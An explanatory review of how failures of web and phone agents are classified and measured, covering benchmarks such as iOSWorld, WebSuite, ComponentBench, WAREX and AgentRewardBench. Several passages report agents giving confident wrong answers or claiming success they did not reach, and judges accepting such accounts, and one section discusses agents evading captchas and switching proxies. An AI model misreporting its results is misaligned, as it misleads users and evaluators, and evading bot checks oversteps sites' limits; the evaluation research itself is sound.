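Reading every trajectory takes time, so some researchers sort failures with a rule. Jang, Woodside and colleagues (2026), in *iOSWorld*, tested phone agents on 133 tasks in 26 purpose-built iPhone apps. Each task has a checklist, and a model judges what fraction of the items the agent completed. They sorted 422 failures by five models into three groups, using only the number of steps and this partial score:

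| Rule | Label | All failures | One app | Several apps | Memory tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used all 50 steps | Budget exhausted | 51% | 14% | 55% | 52% |
| Stopped sooner, score of at least 0.67 | Premature stop | 23% | 48% | 24% | 18% |
| Stopped sooner, score below 0.67 | Gave up | 26% | 38% | 21% | 31% |

The rule takes little effort to apply, anyone can reproduce it, and it works well on clear cases. For example, "premature stop" is the right description of a run in which GPT-5.4, asked to book a ride, reported the fare and arrival time correctly but stopped at the "Request" button after 8 steps, scoring 0.80.

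Other cases are less clear. Claude Opus 4.6 stopped after 44 steps of planning a game day with a score of 0.65, so the run was classified as "gave up". The average task has 8.4 checklist items, so completing one more would normally have made this a premature stop. The judge's scores differ from human scores by 0.10 on average, five times this run's distance from the threshold.

The rule also ignores what the agent said. If an agent confidently reported the wrong restaurant after ten steps and its score were low, the rule would count it as giving up, although the agent believed it had finished. The rule works only on runs already known to have failed, because a short run is often a quick success. GPT-5.4 averaged 12 steps on tasks in one app and passed 81.5% of them.

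The label "budget exhausted" covers the widest range of causes. In one run, Opus 4.6 had only screenshots. It reached the checkout of a food-delivery app, then used its remaining steps trying to switch on a payment confirmation, and never opened the second app it needed. When it also had the accessibility tree, the same model finished the task in 22 steps. The first run failed because of an interaction error, not because the agent misjudged whether the task was finished.

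In another run, on a task about commuting patterns, Opus went through the ride app, the emailed receipts and the bank transactions but reached the step limit before it finished entering the data in a spreadsheet. A higher limit might have let it finish, since its success rate on memory tasks rose from 17% at 30 steps to 54% at 50. Jang and colleagues chose not to separate the runs in this group that were stuck in loops from those where the agent was still working on the task. Their automatic test for loops, three nearly identical actions in a row, also flagged harmless scrolling, so people would have had to review the runs to separate them reliably.

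### Failures that agents report and failures they miss

If an agent reports that it could not set the dates, the user can take over, but a confident wrong answer may lead the user to book the wrong hotel. Abuelsaad, Akkil and colleagues (2024), in *Agent-E*, measured both kinds of failure in an early web agent built on GPT-4 Turbo. They called a failure "self-aware" if the agent's final message said it had not completed the task, and "oblivious" if the agent gave a wrong answer or did the wrong thing without noticing. Five people ran the WebVoyager tasks and judged the results, and the failures were then labelled by hand as one kind or the other.

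| Tasks | Reported failures | Unnoticed failures | All failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 15 websites | 14.1% | 12.8% | 26.9% |
| Booking.com | 4.5% | 68.2% | 72.7% |
| Google Flights | 57.1% | 7.1% | 64.3% |

These failure rates are percentages of all tasks, not just failed ones. The agent failed often on both travel sites, but it usually reported its failures on Google Flights and almost never did on Booking.com. Although each website has only about 40 to 46 tasks, this difference is too large to be due to chance in sampling.

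Abuelsaad and colleagues found that failures the agent reported typically had technical causes, such as a button it could not operate, while failures it did not notice often came from overlooked requirements. These two groups are not the same as interaction errors and reasoning errors. An interaction error can cause an unnoticed failure, as on Google Flights, where a date in the wrong format could reset without the agent noticing. An agent that declares a feasible task impossible correctly reports that it has not done the task, but makes a reasoning error about why.

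A lower rate of reported failure is not always an improvement. After training on Parallel WebBench, the best agent left 68 fewer questions without a readable answer but gave 51 more wrong or incomplete answers.

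## Interaction errors: actions that fail on real pages

GPT-5.4's trouble with Doodle's calendar began with an interaction error. The model chose the right step, but its actions did not select any meeting times. In the run that Zhang and colleagues published, the model identified the cause, writing that the time cells "aren't exposing stable browser controls".

In most trajectories, the only sign of a failed action is a click followed by a page that looks the same as before. Lutz, Bohra and colleagues (2024), in *WILBUR*, saw this so often with their text-only web agent that they had it compare the page before and after every step. But an unchanged page does not prove an interaction error. In one of their examples, the agent clicks a button that the site has disabled until the user fills in a form. If the agent could see the empty fields, this is a reasoning error, because it should have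 filled them in first.

### Six ways for a right step to fail

When an agent picks an element by its number, the number can go stale if the page redraws before the agent acts. In an example from *Building Browser Agents* (Vardanyan, 2025), number 10 is a "Cancel" button when the agent reads the page and a "Delete" button by the time it clicks. If the old element is gone and its number has not been reused, the trajectory contains an error such as "Ref detached from the DOM" (the DOM is the browser's live tree of page elements). If a new element has the same number, the log records a successful click, and the mistake is visible only in the next view of the page. Vardanyan, who founded a browser-agent company, attaches a version number to every reference so that the harness can reject old ones.

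A cookie notice or other pop-up can also cover the target. The screenshot shows the obstruction, and the log may contain an error such as "Element not clickable". An agent that reads only the accessibility tree may get no warning, because the tree can list a covered button as if it were uncovered. Its trajectory then shows repeated clicks on that button.

When a site builds its own dropdown or date picker instead of using the browser's, the standard command for choosing an option may do nothing, in which case the agent has to click the menu open and then click the option. The trajectory shows a command with the right option, followed by an error or an unchanged field. According to *ScaleCUA* (2025), common automation tools leave the open list of a browser's own dropdown out of their screenshots, because the browser draws it outside the page. The agent's click opens the list, but the next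 screenshot looks as if the click had failed. By the two-question test, this click was not an error, and the fault lies in what the harness shows the agent afterwards.

Some controls sit inside a frame (a page embedded in another page) or a shadow DOM (a part of the page whose internal structure the browser keeps separate). WILBUR could not act inside either, which hurt its results on Apple's site and GitHub. The typical sign of this problem is a control that appears in the screenshot but not in the agent's list of elements. A text-only agent's input omits the control entirely, so its failure can look like bad planning. Google Sheets and Figma pose a similar problem because they draw most of their interface as one picture with no separate elements to select.

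An action can fail because the page has not finished loading. A button may be missing, or it may be visible before the code that makes it work has loaded. In the trajectory, the action fails, then works a few seconds later. If a loading symbol was on the screen, the agent should have waited, and the early click was a reasoning error.

Finally, an agent that works from screenshots can click on the wrong coordinates. The days in a typical date picker are only about 24 pixels across. When Vardanyan tested Atlas, OpenAI's browser, in October 2025, it often missed the right day and sometimes spent several minutes on one calendar. The harness can also cause missed clicks. During one test run in *CI4A* (2026), a paper on giving agents direct access to page controls, a small difference in display settings shifted all the coordinates, and every click on a date missed. The trajectory shows a mismatch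 between the target the agent names and the place it clicks. If every click misses in the same direction, the display settings are a more likely cause than an error by the model in locating the target.

### Testing one control at a time

One way to measure interaction errors is to leave out most of the task. A researcher can give the agent a page with a single slider, tell it to turn up the volume, and check whether the slider moves. Li and Waldo (2024), in *WebSuite*, built tests like this around a taxonomy of eleven web actions in three categories:

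- Operational actions are clicking, typing and selecting options.
- Navigational actions are going to an address, using a menu, and moving back or forward.
- Informational actions are finding information, filtering it, searching, filling in a form, and reviewing information for correctness.

Each action covers several kinds of control, so "click" includes buttons, links, sliders and switches. The controls log what the agent does to them, and a script checks the log or the submitted form. Li and Waldo ran each task eight times with two agents: natbot, a simple text-based agent from 2022, and SeeAct, which also uses screenshots. Both are long out of date, but the results illustrate the method:

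| Category | Action | natbot | SeeAct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operational | Click | 73.6% | 72.2% |
| Operational | Type | 100% | 95.8% |
| Operational | Select options | 100% | 70.3% |
| Navigational | Use a menu | 93.8% | 81.3% |
| Informational | Find information | 53.1% | 34.4% |
| Informational | Filter or sort | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| Informational | Fill in a form | 18.8% | 43.8% |

The menu figures come from the results for individual controls. Li and Waldo's summary gives higher ones (100% and 95.8%), which do not match.

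Results on individual controls vary more than the averages show. Neither agent ever moved a slider correctly, and SeeAct failed every test of one kind of dropdown that natbot passed every time. Li and Waldo suggest that an agent with weak operational scores needs better tools, while one with weak informational scores needs a better model. One of natbot's failures fits the second case. When asked to show only orders from the USA, it applied the filter to names instead of countries, which shows that a test of a single control can also pick up reasoning errors.

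Agents can also do worse in a longer task than in isolated tests. SeeAct clicked the right link in 3 of 8 isolated trials, but in none of 13 attempts during two shopping tasks. (Li and Waldo describe its isolated performance as high, but their detailed results put it at 37.5%.) The script's results showed that links were the problem, but a person had to watch the agent to discover that SeeAct was clicking the box around the link instead of the link itself. The test pages were also unusually plain, and small details in their code affected the results. For example, natbot could not use icon buttons until Li and Waldo added a text label to the HTML.

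In *ComponentBench*, Guan, Lin and colleagues (2026) apply the same idea to newer models on a much larger scale. Their 2,910 tasks cover 97 types of control, and a person needs a median of two steps per task. They kept the tasks and the harness fixed and changed only how the model saw the page and pointed at elements. In one condition, the model received a screenshot and the accessibility tree and chose elements by number. In another, it received only the screenshot and gave coordinates.

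| Model | Elements by number | Coordinates only |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89.6% | 85.4% |
| GPT-5 mini | 83.1% | 48.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.5% | 83.8% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 79.1% | 77.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 77.7% | 63.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 77.0% | 50.5% |

GPT-5 mini scored 34 points lower on the same tasks without the accessibility tree. Most of the drop is probably due to poorer grounding, although the tree also gives the model information that it might misread in a screenshot. GPT-5.4 did slightly better without the tree.

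The hardest controls were ones that people operate with a single drag. The average success rate was 24.4% for resizable table columns, 38.3% for the bars that divide a window, and 39.9% for sliders that set a range. Agents usually found the right slider but could not set it to the exact value.

Guan and colleagues also used rules to sort 8,864 failed runs by mechanism. In 20.2% the agent could not set a slider or similar control precisely, and in 19.9% it lost an open menu or a selection before confirming it. Only 3.6% involved choosing a wrong value. The other 96.4% may still include reasoning errors, since in 11.6% of the failures the agent left out a confirmation such as "Apply", and in 11.2% it acted on the wrong element, sometimes the wrong one of several similar tables. The rules also start from an expected mechanism for each type of control and adjust it using the trajectory, so the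 results partly reflect those initial assumptions.

Of the failed runs, 55.8% ended in a loop. Loops were common under every mechanism, which is good evidence that they are usually a symptom of being stuck, not a separate cause of failure.

A tempting next step is to calculate success on whole tasks from success on single controls. If a task needs $n$ interactions that each succeed with probability $p$, and they are independent, then

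$$P(\text{all succeed}) = p^n, \qquad \text{for example } 0.8^5 \approx 0.33.$$

Real tasks can be easier or harder than the assumption implies, because an agent can often retry, but a crowded page can make every interaction harder. In ComponentBench, moderate clutter lowered agents' scores by 14.3 points when they used coordinates and by 0.2 points when they used numbered elements. GPT-5.4 did better with coordinates on clean pages (86.1% against 81.6%) but with numbered elements on moderately cluttered ones (82.3% against 72.6%). Guan and colleagues have not yet tested whether their scores predict success on longer tasks.

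*WebPageBench* offers a compromise, which is to keep the whole task and swap one control. An agent might buy the same train ticket twice, first choosing the date in a pop-up calendar and then typing it into a date field. The difference in success between the two versions is the sensitivity gap:

$$\Delta = \text{success with the original control} - \text{success with the replacement}$$

This tests the control in context, but the gap does not identify the cause. The typed field requires the agent to convert "4 October 2026" into the format the field expects, and an agent that can operate the page may still get the format wrong. The published results do not separate the original tasks from their variants, so gaps for individual controls are not yet available.

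### Injecting faults into existing benchmarks

Researchers can also take a benchmark that works and break it in a controlled way. Kara, Faisal and Nath (2025), in *WAREX*, route the agent's traffic through a proxy, a program that sits between the browser and the website and can alter what passes through. Neither the agent nor the benchmark needs to change. They tested three faults:

- A network error delays the page by ten seconds and then shows an error page.
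- A server error replaces the page with an HTTP 500 message.
- A JavaScript delay holds back the page's scripts for ten seconds, so that images or buttons are missing or do not work.

They expected a capable agent to reload the page in each case. In a second round, they added an instruction to refresh the page after temporary errors. All the agents ran on GPT-4o, but each benchmark used a different harness:

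| Benchmark | No fault | Network error | Network error, with instruction | Server error | Server error, with instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena, 660 tasks | 12.4% | 3.7% | 7.1% | 5.3% | 9.0% |
| REAL, 112 tasks on copies of popular sites | 17.0% | 4.5% | 3.6% | 7.1% | 8.9% |
| WebVoyager, 643 tasks | 42.0% | 2.0% | 41.0% | 30.0% | 41.0% |

(The results disagree about one cell. The text reports a gain of only 0.25% from the instruction for server errors on WebVoyager, but the detailed figures imply 11 points.)

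The drops are large, but interaction errors are only part of the reason. On WebArena, network errors cut the average run from 12.6 steps to 3.2, because agents saw the error page and reported that the task was infeasible. Reloading was still possible, so many of these runs ended in stopping errors. The extra instruction gives a rough idea of how much the agent's response mattered. For network errors on WebArena, it recovered

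$$\frac{7.1 - 3.7}{12.4 - 3.7} \approx 39\%$$

of the lost success. It recovered nearly all of it on WebVoyager and none on REAL. The instruction did not repair the connection, so any real gain had to come from better decisions after the fault.

JavaScript delays harmed performance more on WebArena and REAL than on WebVoyager, where success rose by 2%. WebVoyager's live sites load many scripts, so delaying five requests per task made little difference, while the simpler sites in the other two benchmarks depend on fewer files. Agents that controlled the browser through Playwright got noticeably worse with delays of more than five seconds, while those using Selenium tolerated delays of up to about thirty seconds.

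The main limitation is that injected faults may not represent how current sites fail. Kara and colleagues based theirs on studies of web failures from 2005 to 2011 and did not measure how often these failures occur on current sites. Their results show what happens to an agent when a page breaks, but not what share of an agent's ordinary failures broken pages cause.

Bai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *StressWeb*, compare several kinds of disturbance on the same 149 tasks. They built ten websites and then altered the appearance, the code, the rules of interaction or the reliability of each one. The outcome is the share of checkpoints that the agent passes, not the share of tasks it completes. Averaged over their eight models, the results are:

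| Condition | Checkpoints passed |
|---|---|
| No disturbance | 53.9% |
| Redundant and misleading page code | 49.9% |
| Actions fail at random, with probability 0.35 | 46.2% |
| Distorted layout | 45.8% |
| Pop-ups | 43.0% |
| Some controls need a double click, with an instruction on the page | 31.3% |
| Some controls need a double click, without an instruction | 26.2% |

Random failures are the clearest interaction errors here, and retrying should overcome most of them. If each attempt fails independently with probability 0.35, three in a row fail only $0.35^3 \approx 4\%$ of the time. Human testers passed every checkpoint, and their average rose from 7.0 steps to 10.3, close to the $7.0/0.65 \approx 10.8$ expected from simple retrying. The agents lost 7.7 points even though they were allowed 100 steps.

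The double-click rule did much more damage, and the on-page instruction recovered only about 5 of the 28 points lost. An agent that keeps single-clicking despite the instruction is making a reasoning error, even though its trajectory (the right element, a click, no result) looks just like an interaction error.

Newer models are still vulnerable to disturbances. *RealGUINoise* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven agents, six of them running GPT-5.5, on web and phone tasks with 42 types of interface noise, including pop-ups and slow pages. Success, defined as completing a task in at least one of three attempts, fell by between 13.8% and 78.6% relative to the undisturbed version. The limit of ten steps per run probably made the drops larger, because closing a pop-up and waiting for a page each use up a step.

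### Repairing the tool

If an agent fails because its tools are faulty, fixing the tools should make it succeed. Invariant Labs' *What we've learned from analyzing hundreds of AI web agent traces* (2024) describes two such tool faults. Invariant Labs found both by searching for repeated actions in the trajectories of SteP, then the leading agent on WebArena.

In the first case, the agent had to find a bar near Carnegie Music Hall. It searched the map for the hall, got no results, and typed a better query. But the typing command added text to the search box without removing what was already there, so the query became "Carnegie Music Hbar near Carnegie Music Hallall" and grew longer with each attempt. The agent issued almost the same command about twenty times. The page contents showed that it had no command for replacing text, whereas a list of its actions alone would have suggested that the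 model was stuck in a pointless loop. Invariant Labs changed the typing command so that it cleared the box first.

The second fault was that WebArena's interface did not let agents choose an option from a dropdown menu. An agent that needed to sort printers by relevance therefore kept clicking "Sort By". Invariant Labs added a command that selects an option by its label.

After these and other changes, success rose from 30% to 46% on WebArena's map tasks and from 24% to 31% on its shop-administration tasks. One way to read such a result is to ask what share of the earlier failures the changes removed:

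$$\frac{46-30}{100-30} \approx 23\% \quad \text{(map)}, \qquad \frac{31-24}{100-24} \approx 9\% \quad \text{(shop administration)}$$

These are not estimates of the share caused by interaction errors, because Invariant Labs also switched to a newer model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and rewrote the prompt to discourage the agent from inventing details or ignoring dates. Isolating the effect of the tool repairs would require running the same model and prompt with and without them. Even that comparison would cover only the faults that somebody had found and fixed.

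A repair can also make the task easier to reason about. One experiment in *CI4A* used a nested dropdown in which the user picks a province, then a city, then a district. An ordinary agent had to open each level to see the next set of options. When the researchers exposed all the options at once and let the agent set the value directly, accuracy rose from 74% to 100% and the average number of steps fell from 4.2 to 1.1. This change removed the need to guess which province contained the right option, as well as the need to click accurately.

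Lutz and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about the tools used by their agent, WILBUR, which solved 53% of WebVoyager tasks. They concluded that many of the remaining failures were "engineering-related, not caused by the model". They blamed date pickers on Google Flights and Booking.com, difficulty imitating the Enter key, the frames and shadow DOM described above, and sites that blocked automated visitors. They did not count how many failures each problem caused.

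On Booking.com, a basic version of Lutz and colleagues' agent solved 4.5% of the tasks, and the full version solved 38.6%. Letting the agent go back after a mistake did not help on its own (2.3%). Most of the gain came after they gave it examples and advice drawn from earlier runs, without adding a special command for date pickers. Some of what looked like an engineering problem was therefore a lack of knowledge about how the site worked.

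### Asking users to mark each step

All these methods require researchers to decide in advance which controls or faults to examine. *BrowserArena* (Anupam, Brown and colleagues, 2025) instead used tasks submitted by users. Each user watched recordings of two agents attempting their task on the open web and marked each step as correct or incorrect, given the goal the agent had written for that step. The study collected 109 usable comparisons between five models, all running in the Browser Use harness.

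This kind of feedback is well suited to finding interaction errors because it compares what the agent meant to do with what it did. It is less suited to finding reasoning errors, because the instructions allow the user to mark a step as correct when the agent sets itself the wrong goal and achieves it.

Anupam and colleagues grouped the comments automatically and chose three recurring problems for closer study: captchas, pop-up banners, and direct navigation, where an agent goes straight to a web address instead of searching first. A pop-up banner can cause an interaction error, while going to an unhelpful site is usually a reasoning error, because the agent planned a poor route. It is debatable whether the agent should be blamed for problems with captchas, and the follow-up tests showed only that models respond to them differently.

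The follow-up test on direct navigation did not reproduce the problem well. Five models each answered 100 trivia questions. They almost always started with a Google search, and only one of the 500 runs went straight to Wikipedia, so the test cannot show how much direct navigation hurts an agent's performance.

For pop-ups, Anupam and colleagues used 80 tasks on the BBC's website, which reliably displayed a privacy notice. A language model read the trajectories and recorded whether each agent noticed the banner, whether it closed it, and whether it said that it had completed the task:

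| Model | Noticed the banner | Closed it, as a share of those noticed | Reported completing the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100% | 7.5% | 2.5% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 98.8% | 17.7% | 3.8% |
| o4-mini | 91.3% | 17.8% | 23.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 4.7% | 7.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0% | None noticed | 53.8% |

The four models that received screenshots usually noticed the banner but rarely closed it, an example of an interaction error. The test covered only early-2025 models on a single site, and other pop-ups may be easier. Kara and colleagues found that agents typically handled harmless pop-ups that had a close button.

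DeepSeek-R1 received no screenshots, never mentioned the banner, and reported success most often. Anupam and colleagues conclude that it misled users. But the last column records only what the agents reported, not whether their answers were right. Some of R1's reports may have been true, because most of the tasks asked for things like the day's headlines, and a banner that covers the headlines in a screenshot does not necessarily remove them from the page's text.

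## Failures caused by the website, the task or the scoring

External failures are caused by the website, the task wording or the scoring rather than by the agent. The website may be down, the task may require something that no longer exists, or the evaluator may reject a correct answer. Researchers have to exclude these failures before counting reasoning and interaction errors, because an annotator who knows that a run failed and has only those two labels to choose from will blame the agent.

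External failures can outnumber the agent's own. *WebFovea* (2026), a paper about an agent that works from screenshots on live websites, sorts 100 tasks by the agent's best result across its runs. The agent got about 55 right. In 13 tasks the reference answer was out of date or used a different definition, and the researchers' network could not reach 16 of the sites. Wrong decisions or paths not found accounted for 3 tasks, gaps in the agent's abilities for about 4, and structural obstacles such as image captchas (tests meant to block automated visitors) for 6. The counts are approximate and overlap. Counting only the best run also hides the agent's occasional mistakes, so a single run would contain more of them.

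An external failure can look like an interaction error, because in both cases a correct step has no effect. *Fara-1.5* uses the label "environment failure" when a page failure, captcha or login wall blocks a correct intention. A workable test for telling the two apart is whether the agent had another way to take the step. If a calendar doesn't respond to clicks but accepts typed dates, the failed click is an interaction error. If the site returns an error to every request, the failure is external. Failing one of WebArena's deliberately impossible tasks is not an external failure, since an agent can pass it by answering "N/A".

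### What removing them does to the percentages

Suppose a study records 100 failures, and its annotators label 50 as reasoning errors and 50 as interaction errors. A second look shows that 15 of the runs really succeeded and that 10 hit an outage. The annotators had called the 15 successes reasoning errors, because the evaluator marked the answers wrong, and the 10 outages interaction errors, because the pages did not respond. (All the numbers are invented.)

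| Label | Recorded failures | Really successes | Outages | Failures left | New share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning error | 50 | 15 | 0 | 35 | 46.7% |
| Interaction error | 50 | 0 | 10 | 40 | 53.3% |
| Total | 100 | 15 | 10 | 75 | 100% |

Interaction errors are now the larger group. The shift is small because the two corrections partly cancel. The reasoning share would have dropped to 25/75 (33%) if all 25 runs had been labeled as reasoning errors, and risen to 50/75 (67%) if all 25 had been labeled as interaction errors. Correcting a study's percentages therefore requires knowing which labels the external failures received, as well as how many there were.

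The success rate also changes. If the agent made 200 runs, its recorded success rate was 50%. Counting the 15 recovered runs as successes and excluding the 10 outages raises it to 115/190, or about 60.5%.

Rejected successes also matter more as agents improve. Let $s$ be the agent's true success rate and $m$ the share of correct runs that the evaluator rejects, and assume for simplicity that it never passes a wrong one. Then

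$$\text{share of recorded failures that are really successes} = \frac{sm}{sm + (1-s)}.$$

With $m = 0.1$, the share is 4% for an agent that truly succeeds 30% of the time and 47% for one that succeeds 90% of the time. A scoring fault that caused few of the recorded failures of 2023 agents could therefore account for nearly half of a current agent's.

### Vague, outdated and blocked tasks

The most detailed audit of task wording concerns WebVoyager. For *Emergence WebVoyager* (Akkil, Allaham and colleagues, 2026), two annotators independently went through all 643 tasks. They found eleven problems, five in how the tasks are framed and six in how researchers run and score them. The framing problems, with the repairs, were:

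| Problem | Original task | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| No fixed website | Find a vegetarian lasagna recipe | Name Allrecipes, and fail an agent that uses another site |
| Unclear goal | "Book" a highly rated hotel, when finding one is enough | Replace "book" with "find" |
| Fixed dates (over 75 tasks) | A hotel in Bali for 1 to 4 January 2024 | Insert dates a set number of days ahead |
| Dependence on the time of day | Locksmiths open now | Locksmiths open at 10 a.m. |
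| Too easy (about 15% of tasks) | The men's 100-metre world record | Replace with a harder task |

The last problem only inflates success, but the others can make a sensible agent fail or lead annotators to disagree about whether a run passed. Some vague wording remains in the revised tasks, such as "highly-rated" in the new hotel task, so Akkil and colleagues also wrote success criteria for each task.

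Updating an old date can make a task harder, because a date further ahead can require more clicks through a calendar, which gives the agent more chances to make an interaction error. Researchers have also changed or dropped tasks by their own standards. According to Akkil and colleagues, Browser Use excluded 55 tasks as impossible, though many were only difficult, and Skyvern, another maker of browser agents, relaxed a request for a five-star cookie recipe to 4.5 stars. The agent's location can also affect the task, because a site may show cookie banners in Europe or hide a sport from visitors in some countries.

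The repaired benchmark has 535 tasks and three rules on outside help:

- A person may step in only when a captcha appears on a website that the task needs.
- The agent may retry only after a failure with a clearly external cause, such as a captcha, a rate limit or a temporary outage.
- It may not retry after an error in reasoning, execution or navigation, which includes bugs in the agent's own software.

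Two researchers reviewed each task, and they agreed 95.9% of the time. That agreement concerns whether a run succeeded, not why it failed.

OpenAI's Operator succeeded on 68.6% of the new tasks, against the 87% that OpenAI had reported for WebVoyager. The two figures are not directly comparable because they come from different task sets. OpenAI removed an unknown number of tasks, and Akkil and colleagues could not establish how it scored the rest. Their version replaces easy tasks with harder ones and counts an answer found on the wrong site as a failure. Several of them work for Emergence AI, which develops a competing agent, Agent-E. Operator dates from early 2025, so neither figure describes current agents. On the new tasks, its success rate ranged from 100% on Apple's site to 35% on Booking.com. Since the rules allow help with captchas and retries after outages, most of the Booking.com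 failures were probably caused by Operator rather than the website.

*Back to Basics* measures the effect of filtering more cleanly, because it scores one agent on both the full and the filtered task sets. The researchers removed 107 WebVoyager tasks: 48 that earlier work treated as impossible, 43 on Cambridge Dictionary, which blocked their browser, and 16 with outdated wording. The agent's success rate rose from 60.3% to 69.2%. Filtering removed about 90 of the 255 recorded failures, or 35%. It also removed 17 runs that the judge had passed, so either some of the removed tasks were possible or the judge was wrong to pass those runs.

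When the same researchers removed 20 tasks on nine blocked sites from Online-Mind2Web, the score rose only from 25.7% to 26.1%. Xue and colleagues had already screened that benchmark for ambiguous tasks, invalid tasks and sites with strong bot protection. Of the 650 tasks they checked from Mind2Web, the older dataset they built on, 47% were invalid or had outdated reference trajectories.

### Correct results that the evaluator rejects

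Some failures come from overly strict scoring rules, and others from vague instructions. *AgentOccam* (2024) reports that for a WebArena task that asks the agent to post a meeting notice, the original rule accepted "Dec 15th" but not "December 15th". *WebChoreArena* (2025) notes that vague WebArena instructions often led agents to reasonable answers that the benchmark marked as failures.

To find out how common this is, Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025), in *AgentRewardBench*, collected 1,302 trajectories from agents built on four models, using tasks from five benchmarks (WebArena, VisualWebArena, AssistantBench, WorkArena and WorkArena++). Six experts reviewed the screenshots, actions and written reasoning. For each trajectory, they judged whether the agent achieved the goal, whether it took unnecessary actions that could have side effects, and whether it looped through actions without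 making progress.

The benchmarks' own rules recognised only 55.9% of the runs that the experts judged successful. One agent was asked for the national park closest to the largest city in Maine, and answered in a full sentence that it was Acadia National Park. This was scored as a failure because the rule accepted only the park's name.

The undercount varied widely across models. The table gives success rates on WebArena. The last column is the difference between the experts' rate and the rules' rate, divided by the share of runs that the rules failed. This is the minimum share of those failed runs that the experts judged successful, because the rules also passed some runs that the experts rejected.

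| Model | Experts | WebArena's rules | GPT-4o as judge | Recorded failures that were successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 55.1% | 30.8% | 64.1% | At least 35% |
| GPT-4o | 42.3% | 25.6% | 50.0% | At least 22% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 33.3% | 29.5% | 52.6% | At least 5% |
| Llama 3.3 | 22.4% | 18.4% | 27.6% | At least 5% |

Rule-based scoring ranked Qwen2.5-VL above GPT-4o, but experts ranked it well below. A study of Claude's and Llama's recorded failures would compare a heavily contaminated sample with a fairly clean one.

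Lù and colleagues also tested 12 model judges, which tended to make the opposite error and pass runs that had failed. None exceeded 70% precision, so at least 30% of the runs each judge passed were failures according to the experts. The best, based on GPT-4o, reached 69.8% precision and recognised 83.1% of the real successes. The judges often accepted the agent's account of what had happened. In one run, the user asked for a box of cereal and the agent stopped after putting it in the cart, but the judge's explanation described a completed purchase.

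The expert labels are imperfect too. Experts agreed on success in 89.3% of GPT-4o's WebArena runs, but no other runs had a second annotator, so the figure may not hold elsewhere. In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026) applied their own criteria to 30 runs that the experts had passed and rejected 8. In one rejected run, the task required an item whose picture was a desktop screenshot, but the agent chose one with a phone screenshot.

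Runs wrongly marked as successes also distort a failure breakdown, because they are left out of it. Experts judged about 16% of the runs that passed under the benchmarks' rules to be failures. Reviewing only the recorded failures would find successes wrongly marked as failures, but it would miss these runs. Akkil and colleagues make the same criticism of Browser Use's WebVoyager result, for which people checked the runs marked "failure" or "unknown" but not those marked "success".

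Newer judges tend to pass fewer failed runs but reject more successful ones. Rosset and colleagues' verifier, which runs on GPT-5.2 and can also categorise each failure, wrongly passed 1% of the failed runs in one human-labelled set and 8% in another, but it wrongly rejected 32% and 31% of the successful runs. This makes it useful for collecting successful runs but riskier for collecting failures to study, since some of the runs it rejects were successful.

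Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, applied the removal step to 150 recorded failures, 93 from the AgentRewardBench collection and 57 from desktop tasks. For each one, they asked whether the agent was at fault before asking what had gone wrong. Two models labelled every run, and two groups of people reviewed 104 of the runs, including all those on which the models disagreed.

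| Source | Recorded failures | Correct result rejected | Broken task | Unclear | Agent's failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | 23 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 18 |
| VisualWebArena | 23 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 18 |
| AssistantBench | 23 | 0 | 5 | 2 | 16 |
| WorkArena | 24 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 23 |
| OSWorld (desktop) | 57 | 8 | 2 | 0 | 47 |
| All | 150 | 16 | 7 | 5 | 122 |

The samples are too small to rank the benchmarks, but the causes of failure differ in ways that fit each benchmark's setup. WebArena's sites are self-hosted and stable, and its problem is answer matching. AssistantBench runs agents on the open web, where they encountered captchas and search engines that no longer worked.

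The count also depends on whether the trajectory includes screenshots. When Dong, Ma and colleagues removed them, one model's count of wrongly rejected results fell from 14 to 8 and the other's from 10 to 6. A study that uses only text logs will therefore tend to overcount the agent's failures.

Better rules can prevent some scoring errors. *WebArena Verified* describes an audit of all 812 WebArena tasks, which clarified ambiguous instructions, replaced crude text matching and checked the site's stored data after tasks that change something. For one baseline agent, this reduced successes wrongly scored as failures by about 11%. Human review is still worthwhile alongside automatic scoring. Gan and colleagues audited WebArena-Lite and found successes recorded as failures.

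### Whether a captcha counts against the agent

Researchers disagree about how to treat a run that a captcha stops. Akkil and colleagues compared eleven WebVoyager results. In three of them, for WILBUR and two versions of Agent-E, runs stopped by captchas counted as failures. Akkil and colleagues could not find out whether the same was true of the other eight.

One reason to count website failures is that they affect users. If a captcha stops an agent from booking a hotel, the user has no booking, whoever is at fault, and a success rate that excludes such runs will overstate how often the agent is useful. Excluding them also makes it easy for evaluators to dismiss failures they would rather not count by blaming the website. Agents can also recover from some website failures. Kara and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on examples of recovery from simulated website failures and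 raised its recovery rate by 88.9% in relative terms. The possibility of recovery is a stronger reason to count outages than captchas, because a page that fails to load may work on the second attempt, while a captcha stays until someone solves it.

The argument against counting captchas as agent failures is that they measure access to a site rather than the agent's ability. *Back to Basics* reports that bot checks became more frequent as more requests came from one address, so its runs on Online-Mind2Web left two minutes between visits to the same site. *Surfer 2* (2025) describes switching between proxies, which changes the address that a site sees, and sending tasks meant for Google to Bing. Any of these measures can raise a score without changing the agent. Akkil and colleagues also call expecting agents to get past captchas on their own "both unrealistic and ethically problematic". If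 a benchmark counts every task blocked by a captcha as a failure, an agent that evades the check can score higher than one that stops and tells the user.

Rosset and colleagues give each run two scores. The process score is the share of available points the agent earned for carrying out the task well. Obstacles outside the agent's control, such as captchas, login walls without credentials and sold-out items, don't lower it. The outcome score is a yes or no for whether the user got what they asked for. An agent that finds the right product but reports that a login wall stopped it can get full marks for process and still fail on outcome. On Online-Mind2Web, an agent built on GPT-5 passed 64.9% of tasks on process and 48.6% on outcome. A run needs only 80% of the points to pass on process, so blocked sites explain only part of that gap.

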